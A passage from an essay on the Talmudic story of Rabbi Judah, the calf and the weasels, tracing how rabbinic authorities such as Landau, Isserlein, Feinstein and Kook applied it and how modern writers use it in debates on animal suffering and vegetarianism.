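Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague known by the title of his responsa, *Noda bi-Yehudah*, used the order of Rabbi Judah's offers to argue that killing an animal is not in itself *tza'ar ba'alei chayim*. Rabbi Judah suggested killing the mules just after hearing that maiming them would cause forbidden suffering. He would hardly have done so if killing broke the same rule, and Rabbi Phinehas objected to killing them on a different ground. Landau held that the prohibition covers pain an animal suffers while alive, so the killing must be quick, and he refused to let people starve an animal to death.

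Joseph Saul Nathanson, a nineteenth-century authority, explained the exchange differently. He thought the danger from the mules was too slight to excuse destroying valuable animals, since Rabbi Judah had kept them for a long time without trouble. But he also held that people may cause an animal pain to relieve comparable human suffering. Even an unlikely threat could justify the brief pain of a swift death, whereas maimed mules would go on suffering. Rabbi Phinehas may therefore have said nothing about the pain of killing because it was justified in this case, so his silence does not prove that killing never counts as *tza'ar ba'alei chayim*.

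Nathanson's reply shows that Landau's conclusion does not necessarily follow. But the reply is less simple, because it requires the danger to be too small to excuse the waste and still large enough to excuse the pain.

It is also unclear how much law the exchange can support. Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian authority, attributed Rabbi Phinehas's objection to maiming the mules to his exceptional piety. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Story of R. Pinchas ben Yair, and Chasidic Stories* reads the mules as a status symbol and the quarrel as a criticism of how Rabbi Judah lived. If that reading is right, no plan for the mules would have satisfied Rabbi Phinehas.

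Landau and Nathanson's dispute does not affect the case of the calf, because the law permits slaughter for food on either view. It could affect the case of the small animals in the Jerusalem Talmud, which people are killing when Rabbi Judah intervenes. For Landau, a quick killing would not violate the ban on animal suffering. Nathanson would ask what human need the killing served.

### The calf and the geese

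The calf story entered legal discussion when Isserlein was asked whether people may pluck feathers from live geese. In his responsum, which Barmash (2007) translates in *Veal Calves*, Isserlein says that plucking is not forbidden if it serves a human use, and neither is clipping a dog's ears and tail to improve its looks. He cites the Talmud's teaching that "animals were created only to serve human beings". Yet people avoid plucking live geese. Isserlein suggests that they may not want to be cruel and may fear punishment, since Rabbi Judah suffered over the calf even though there is "absolute permission" to slaughter a calf for food.

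Isserlein relies on the claim about animals' purpose to permit the plucking, then cites the punishment of Rabbi Judah, who had made the same claim to a calf. He can do both because he uses the claim only to decide what the law allows, and Heaven may still expect more than the law requires.

Isserles included the ruling in his glosses, writing that plucking live geese is permitted but that people refrain from it because it is cruel. He left out the calf and the fear of punishment, so a reader of the code would not know that Isserlein had linked this restraint to Rabbi Judah.

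Bleich explains Isserlein's use of the story through the idea of conduct beyond the letter of the law (*lifnim mi-shurat ha-din*). The law sets standards that ordinary people can meet. People at a higher moral level must meet a higher standard, but only heaven can hold them to it, because no human court can measure a person's moral level. This explains how Rabbi Judah could suffer for a lawful act. It is less convincing in the case of the geese, because Isserlein was describing the habits of ordinary people, who apparently thought that heaven might punish them too.

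Isserlein says outright that slaughtering the calf was permitted and that Rabbi Judah was punished anyway. Eliyahu Klatzkin, another rabbinic authority, thought Isserlein was stating binding law, "for if the matter were permitted there would be no suspicion of punishment". If Klatzkin were right, the story would support a legal duty, but his argument assumes that no one is punished for a permitted act, which contradicts Isserlein.

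Judah Leib Zirelson finds it inconceivable that heaven punished Rabbi Judah for letting people slaughter a calf for meat. He attributes the punishment to Rabbi Judah's sharp remark, which served no purpose. Plucking live geese is unnecessary in the same way, since people can take quills from dead birds. When a need cannot be met otherwise, Zirelson sees no special piety in sparing an animal discomfort. He points out that the *Shulchan Arukh* lets people tie up animals as a wall for the whole Sabbath, and that its commentators do not advise against it. His test of necessity connects the calf and the geese better than Bleich's explanation does. But it doesn't account for the weasels, because sweeping is the ordinary way to get animals off the floor, yet heaven rewarded Rabbi Judah for stopping it.

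Barmash, writing for the Conservative movement, goes further than Isserlein and Isserles. Her responsum treats cruelty as a separate prohibition that human need does not override, and applies it to the close confinement and poor feeding of veal calves. The movement's law committee approved the responsum by nine votes to five, with seven abstentions. The responsum makes the story relevant to how farmers raise calves, but only by turning what Isserlein had offered as a possible reason for a custom into a prohibition.

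Moshe Feinstein, a leading American Orthodox authority, discussed the weasels in a responsum from about 1980 on whether people may kill flies and mosquitoes. *Unpacking the Iggerot* (Kurtz, 2025) explains that Feinstein permitted it and then had to account for Rabbi Judah's order to leave the weasels alone. He answered that the story is about holy men who go beyond what the law requires, and that there is no piety in sparing an animal that is causing people distress. He still advised people not to kill insects directly with their hands when they could avoid it, because each killing makes a person less sensitive to cruelty. But Rabbi Judah did not reserve this mercy for holy men, since he told his maidservant to spare the weasels because God's mercy covers all His works.

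## How is the story used in modern arguments about animals?

Outside legal writing, some modern authors use the story to argue against eating meat, and others use it to defend Judaism against the charge that it excludes animals from moral concern.

### Rav Kook and the end of meat

Abraham Isaac Kook (1865–1935), the first Ashkenazi Chief Rabbi in the Land of Israel, discussed the calf in *Afikim ba-Negev* ("Streams in the Desert"), an essay that a Hebrew monthly serialised in 1903 and 1904. His disciple David Cohen later collected passages on animals from this and another essay under the title *A Vision of Vegetarianism and Peace*. Kook was mainly explaining the reasons for the commandments, although the collection's title suggests a vegetarian manifesto.

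Kook thinks every sensitive person senses that killing animals for human needs and pleasures is a moral failing, even if the feeling is now only an ember under a heap of ashes. What he calls "cruel philosophies" try to argue this feeling away, but the sages instead told the story of Rabbi Judah and the calf. Kook concludes that a God who is merciful to all creatures could not have decreed for all time that people must shed blood, against their own conscience, in order to live.

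Kook accepts that God permits meat for now, but he argues from Genesis that the permission will end. God gives Adam only plants to eat (1:29) and allows meat only after the Flood (9:3), and Kook finds it inconceivable that humanity should lose for ever a moral level it once had. Deuteronomy 12:20 lets people eat meat when they crave it, and Kook finds a hidden rebuke in the wording. He reads it to mean that the permission will lapse once people feel about animal flesh as they now feel about human flesh, because they will no longer crave it.

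Rav Kook Torah's *Shemini*, a modern adaptation of the essay's sixth chapter, arranges this history in four stages:

1. In Eden, people may not kill animals for food.
2. After the Flood, God permits meat.
3. At Sinai, the Torah limits the harm through the dietary laws, which exclude predators, and the rules of slaughter, which aim at a quick death.
4. In a future age, people return to the diet of Eden.

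Kook's essay contains all of these ideas, but the adapter put them into the numbered scheme. The adapter also wrote the line "The slaughterhouse is not the calf's ultimate destiny", which does not appear in Kook's own passage on the calf. Kook comes closest to saying this when he explains the ban on cooking a kid in its mother's milk. In David Sears's translation, *Rav Kook on Vegetarianism*, he tells meat-eaters that the kid's purpose is "not merely to be food for your sharp teeth". The word "merely" allows for the kid to be food as well, at least for the present.

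Sherira had also denied that God made the calf to be slaughtered, but he promised that God would repay that particular animal. Kook expects later calves to be spared, but he offers nothing to the one that wept into Rabbi Judah's robe, which was born too early.

Kook also has to explain why a merciful God permitted meat at all. The adaptation borrows an answer from Joseph Albo, a Spanish Jewish philosopher who died in 1444. Sefaria's *Rabbi Joseph Albo* traces his reasoning from the story of Cain and Abel. Cain believed that people and animals were equal, so he thought he had no right to kill an animal even for God, and he offered vegetables. Abel thought people were superior enough to animals to sacrifice sheep, but he did not see that the human soul is different in kind. When God accepted Abel's sheep, Cain inferred that killing animals was allowed. Since he saw no difference between an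 animal and his brother, he killed Abel. Cain's descendants kept his belief and filled the earth with violence until the Flood. God then let Noah's family eat animals, to stamp out the belief that people and animals were equal.

Albo did not think this made killing animals good. *Did God Originally Intend the World to Be Vegetarian?* quotes his view that killing them breeds cruelty and rage and accustoms people to bloodshed.

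Bleich, in Sefaria's *Vegetarianism and Judaism*, notices that the argument doesn't explain why Noah's descendants would not reason, as Cain had, from permission to kill animals to permission to kill people. He suggests that the Flood had already taught them otherwise. In a Talmudic parable (Sanhedrin 108a), a father takes down a wedding canopy because his son has died, and God likewise destroys the animals because he created them only for man. This would fill that gap, but only by bringing back, in a broader form, Rabbi Judah's claim about why animals were created. Genesis has a simpler answer. In the speech permitting meat, God also forbids shedding human blood, because he made people in his image.

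The adaptation also hides a difference between Albo and Kook. Bleich points out that Albo worried about how slaughter affects human character, and thought Cain's error was to spare animals in the belief that they were equal to humans. Kook, by contrast, writes about the justice owed to the animals themselves.

Kook is difficult to cite in favour of vegetarianism today, mainly because he argued against imposing it before the future age. He thought it ludicrous for people who still hated and killed one another to attend to animals as if they had settled every human wrong. He warned that people would go on craving meat, and that if the law equated killing animals with murder, they might eat human flesh just as readily. He also thought people needed to feel far above animals in order to behave better than them. Finally, he argued that wicked people could soothe their consciences by being kind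 to animals while they slaughtered human beings. Bleich finds this last argument almost prophetic, and recalls Germans who watched their Jewish neighbours go to their deaths and then fussed over the pets left behind.

These arguments vary in strength. A vegetarian can also oppose war and racial hatred, and Jains have refused meat for many centuries without turning to cannibalism. The point about conscience is stronger, but Maimonides and *Sefer ha-Hinnukh* expected the opposite effect, that gentleness with animals would make people gentler with one another.

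Bleich objects to making abstinence from meat a moral norm, but not to individuals who give up meat because it repels them, since Deuteronomy ties the permission to eat meat to the desire for it. Kook himself, in a letter in Orot's *Rav Kook on Shehitah versus Vegetarianism*, calls slaughter a necessity in this world. He proposes leaving the work to men of less refined feeling, with educated ethicists supervising them to prevent barbarity. This arrangement is uneasy because Rabbi Judah had also left the slaughter to someone else.

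### The calf and the dinner table

Advocates of vegetarianism tend to drop Kook's waiting period. In *When the Famous Rabbi Met the Frightened Calf*, Cohan (2015) tells readers that they face Rabbi Judah's choice whenever they decide what to eat. Cohan says they can either support cruelty by eating animals that lived in misery and died violently, or eat what grows from the earth.

In Cohan's loose retelling, the calf arrives in Rabbi Judah's front yard, the weasels are nesting in a spare bedroom, and the calf is killed later that day. The first two details are harmless, but the killing affects the argument because it makes Rabbi Judah responsible for a death that no ancient version reports. Cohan also has to assume that mercy to the calf meant not eating it, which the Talmud does not say. His stronger point is about how farm animals live now. If they suffer for their whole lives, a reader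 can see a lack of mercy in how they are raised without deciding whether slaughtering them is wrong.

The Jewish Initiative for Animals (JIFA, 2016) uses the passage more cautiously. Its community study guide places the passage under the heading "Compassion to animals is rewarded", in a part on how concern for animals benefits humans. The Babylonian Talmud supports the heading, but Rabbi Judah did not know that sparing the weasels would cure him. The reward would look less deserved if he had spared them to get it.

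### Aaron Gross and the Agriprocessors cattle

In 2004 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals released hidden-camera footage from Agriprocessors, a kosher slaughterhouse in Postville, Iowa. It showed workers cutting out the windpipes and gullets of cows that were still conscious, some of which walked about with the organs hanging from them. The scholar of religion Aaron Gross starts from this footage in *The Question of the Animal and Religion* (2014). *Kari Weil on Gross's Question of the Animal and Religion* describes Gross's shame, as a human being and as a Jew, at what he saw.

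The dispute over the meat resembled the puzzle about the calf because the slaughter could be merciless and the meat still lawful. Gross reports in *When Kosher Isn't Kosher* that Tzvi Hersh Weinreb, executive vice president of the Orthodox Union, a major certifier of kosher food, told the *New York Times* that removing the organs was "especially inhumane". Weinreb also said in a formal statement that the kosher status of all the company's meat "was never compromised".

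In his book, Gross reads the calf as a subject, a being with its own point of view. *Moses and the Kid, Judah and the Calf* quotes him as saying that the calf "faces the rabbi" and asks with gestures and tears not to be killed. The idea of a face that demands an answer comes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Gross also draws on Jacques Derrida, who argued that the single word "animal" groups very different creatures together and helps people suppress their pity for any one of them. Rabbi Judah's reply fits that description well, because he answers a particular calf crying into his clothes with a statement about what calves in general are for.

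Gross thinks the encounter changes Rabbi Judah, who at first assumes that God intended animals for human use and by the end believes that all God's works are owed compassion. In between, he learns through his own body what it is to be helpless. The young animals on his floor are also helpless, since they still depend on their mother. In Ancient Jew Review's *The Uppity Donkey and the Distraught Rabbi*, Beth Berkowitz, a scholar of rabbinic literature, describes Gross as tracing a tension between "ascendancy" and "kindness" through many rabbinic texts. In this story, Rabbi Judah's kindness comes thirteen years after his ascendancy.

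Kimberley Patton of Harvard, in an endorsement on Farm Forward's *The Question of the Animal and Religion*, pairs the calf's plea with the screams of the cattle in Postville. Better methods could have spared the cattle the worst of what the camera recorded, but the calf pleaded before anyone had cut it, and no improvement in technique would have met its request.

Weil asks whether it is enough to be kind while killing, and whether people should regard slaughter itself as a crime. She says Gross gives no simple answer but sees the danger. He asks whether people who can kill animals and think themselves kind might use the same habit of mind to dominate other human beings. Gross founded Farm Forward, which campaigns against factory farming and promotes traditional husbandry, so it does not demand an end to slaughter.

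Orthodox critics could object to the whole approach. According to Weil, their first response to the footage was largely to deny wrongdoing and blame antisemitism. She also describes a more principled position, that the law comes from God and people must obey it without expecting to understand his reasons. On that view, a cow's face cannot change what is kosher. The calf story makes it hard to claim that heaven asks only for obedience to the law, but it does not refute this view, since heaven never calls the slaughter unlawful.

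### Moses and the stray kid

In *Moses and the Kid, Judah and the Calf* (2023), Geoffrey Claussen takes up Gross's reading and compares Rabbi Judah with Moses. A story in Exodus Rabbah, a rabbinic commentary on Exodus, explains why God chose Moses as leader. Moses was tending his father-in-law's flock when a kid ran away, and he followed it to a pool, where it drank. He said that he had not known it was thirsty and that it must be tired. He carried it back on his shoulder, and God declared him fit to shepherd Israel. Natan Tzevi Finkel, an early twentieth-century leader of the Musar movement, linked this story to Rabbi Judah's and held that a leader must be able to work out what each creature needs and have compassion for it.

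Claussen imagines Rabbi Judah learning pity while Moses, who starts with it, grows harder. Soon after Moses shows pity, God commands every Israelite household to slaughter a kid, and at Sinai Moses dashes the blood of slaughtered animals on the altar and the people. By then, Claussen suggests, he might have answered an animal hiding in his robe just as Rabbi Judah did. Claussen thinks the calf made a deeper impression because it begged for its life and Rabbi Judah suffered years of pain for refusing it, whereas the kid Moses pitied asked him for nothing. He finds Moses more typical. Many people who watch slaughterhouse footage feel pity but go on eating meat while cherishing particular animals of their own.

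The contrast works only if Moses changed, and the story of the kid does not show that he did. He carries the animal back to its owner's flock. A shepherd can pity a tired kid and see no conflict in slaughtering another.

The evidence for Rabbi Judah's half of the contrast is no stronger. Claussen admits that Rabbi Judah's compassion may have extended only to the small animals on his floor, and that he may have disavowed it when he edited the Mishnah, which preserves the laws of animal sacrifice. Claussen prefers to imagine that Rabbi Judah changed permanently, perhaps late in life. If the change came after he edited the Mishnah, the text would not be evidence against it, but the Talmud does not give the order of events.

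### A defence of Judaism

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer blamed Judaism for the European belief that people have no moral duties to animals. Later critics have made similar charges. Saeed, in *Squashing the Beef* (2022), cites Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, as blaming Jewish and Greek thought, which he says came together in Christianity. The American animal rights lawyer Steven Wise blames the idea of a "Great Chain of Being", in which lower creatures exist to serve higher ones, and says Jewish and Christian thinkers took it from the Greeks.

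That extends Rabbi Judah's claim about the calf to all of nature. The story is an obvious reply, because heaven punishes a great rabbi just after he makes that claim. Elijah Schochet, in *Animal Life in Jewish Tradition* (1984), calls it a "powerful narrative" and stresses that both the punishment and the forgiveness depend on compassion for animals. Saeed opens with Schochet's account and follows him in noting that the animals' usefulness plays no apparent part in the story, and that Rabbi Judah's eminence shows how serious the matter is.

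Saeed also raises the old question of what was wrong with a lawful slaughter. He treats it as one example of a nearly universal tension, since legal and religious systems often say that animals have great worth, but most of them let people kill them for food.

His main argument is that American animal advocates should see observant Jews and Muslims as allies. American law treats animals as property. The federal Humane Slaughter Act excludes poultry, which makes up about 95 per cent of farmed animals, and state legislatures have shielded farming practices that the industry considers acceptable. He argues that Jewish and Islamic law treat animals as more than property.

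The story shows that Judaism contains more than the purpose claim, but not that Jews abandoned the claim. Isserlein and *Sefer ha-Hinnukh* both upheld a broader form of it, and God does too in the parable of the wedding canopy. The legal comparison also has a weakness, because it compares American law as farmers experience it with religious law as the texts state it. Agriprocessors, for example, worked under religious supervision, and its certifier still defended the meat.

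Saeed finds the same tension in Islam. He cites two hadith, reports about Muhammad and his followers, in which God forgives all the sins of a prostitute and of an unnamed man because each gave water to a thirsty dog. He asks how one small kindness could morally outweigh the rest of a life. Readers of the Talmud have asked the same about the weasels. *The Cowering Calf and the Thirsty Dog* (2016), an essay by Beth Berkowitz and Marion Katz, pairs the calf and dog stories and discusses how Jewish and Islamic texts address kindness to animals through stories and laws.

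The dogs resemble the weasels more than the calf, since nobody in the reports wants to eat them and people give up little by helping them. Saeed gets closer to the calf's case with a story about an early follower of Muhammad who put out breadcrumbs for ants because he feared the ants would testify before God that he had failed them as a neighbour. Saeed asks why a religion with this much concern for ants permits the slaughter of animals far more like human beings.

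English literature has a parallel in Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, in which a sailor shoots an albatross, suffers terribly, and finds relief when he blesses the water snakes. In his 1910 translation of the Genesis Rabbah version, Collins calls the creature Rabbi Judah spares "a little reptile", which brings the two tales closer. But the sailor kills the bird himself and for no reason, so his punishment is much easier to explain than Rabbi Judah's.

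### A small pool of passages

In *Bad Cats and Bad Rabbis*, Berkowitz complains that scholars who study animals as subjects in rabbinic literature draw on "a very limited pool of passages". Her two examples are the Talmud's discussion of animal suffering and the story of the calf. Her complaint matters for both Gross and Saeed, because a famous and unusual story can make the rabbis look more troubled about animals than they generally were.

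Berkowitz looks instead to the law of damages, which deals with animals that break things, eat crops and injure people. In one story (Bava Kamma 80a–b), three rabbis arrive at a celebration for a baby boy and argue at the door over who should go in first. While they argue, a cat bites off the baby's hand. One of the rabbis, Rav, rules that people may kill cats and may not keep them. Berkowitz argues that the Talmud casts doubt on the ruling by placing it after the quarrel, so that Rav seems to condemn every cat to avoid blaming himself. Like Rabbi Judah, Rav passes judgment on a whole kind of animal, but heaven does not correct him as it corrected Rabbi Judah, so readers have to find the criticism themselves.

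Her book *What Animals Teach Us About Families* (2026) starts from four biblical laws about animal parents and their young. In an interview about the book, Columbia News' *What Can Animals Teach Us About Families?* (2026), she does not mention Rabbi Judah's calf, but she questions the usual view that these laws teach compassion. A Jew may not slaughter a mother and her young on the same day but may slaughter the young one the next day, and she asks what sort of compassion this is if the animal never experiences it. One could ask the same about Sherira's merciful man, who shelters the calf and then lets it be slaughtered, although his calf would at least have had a short rest.
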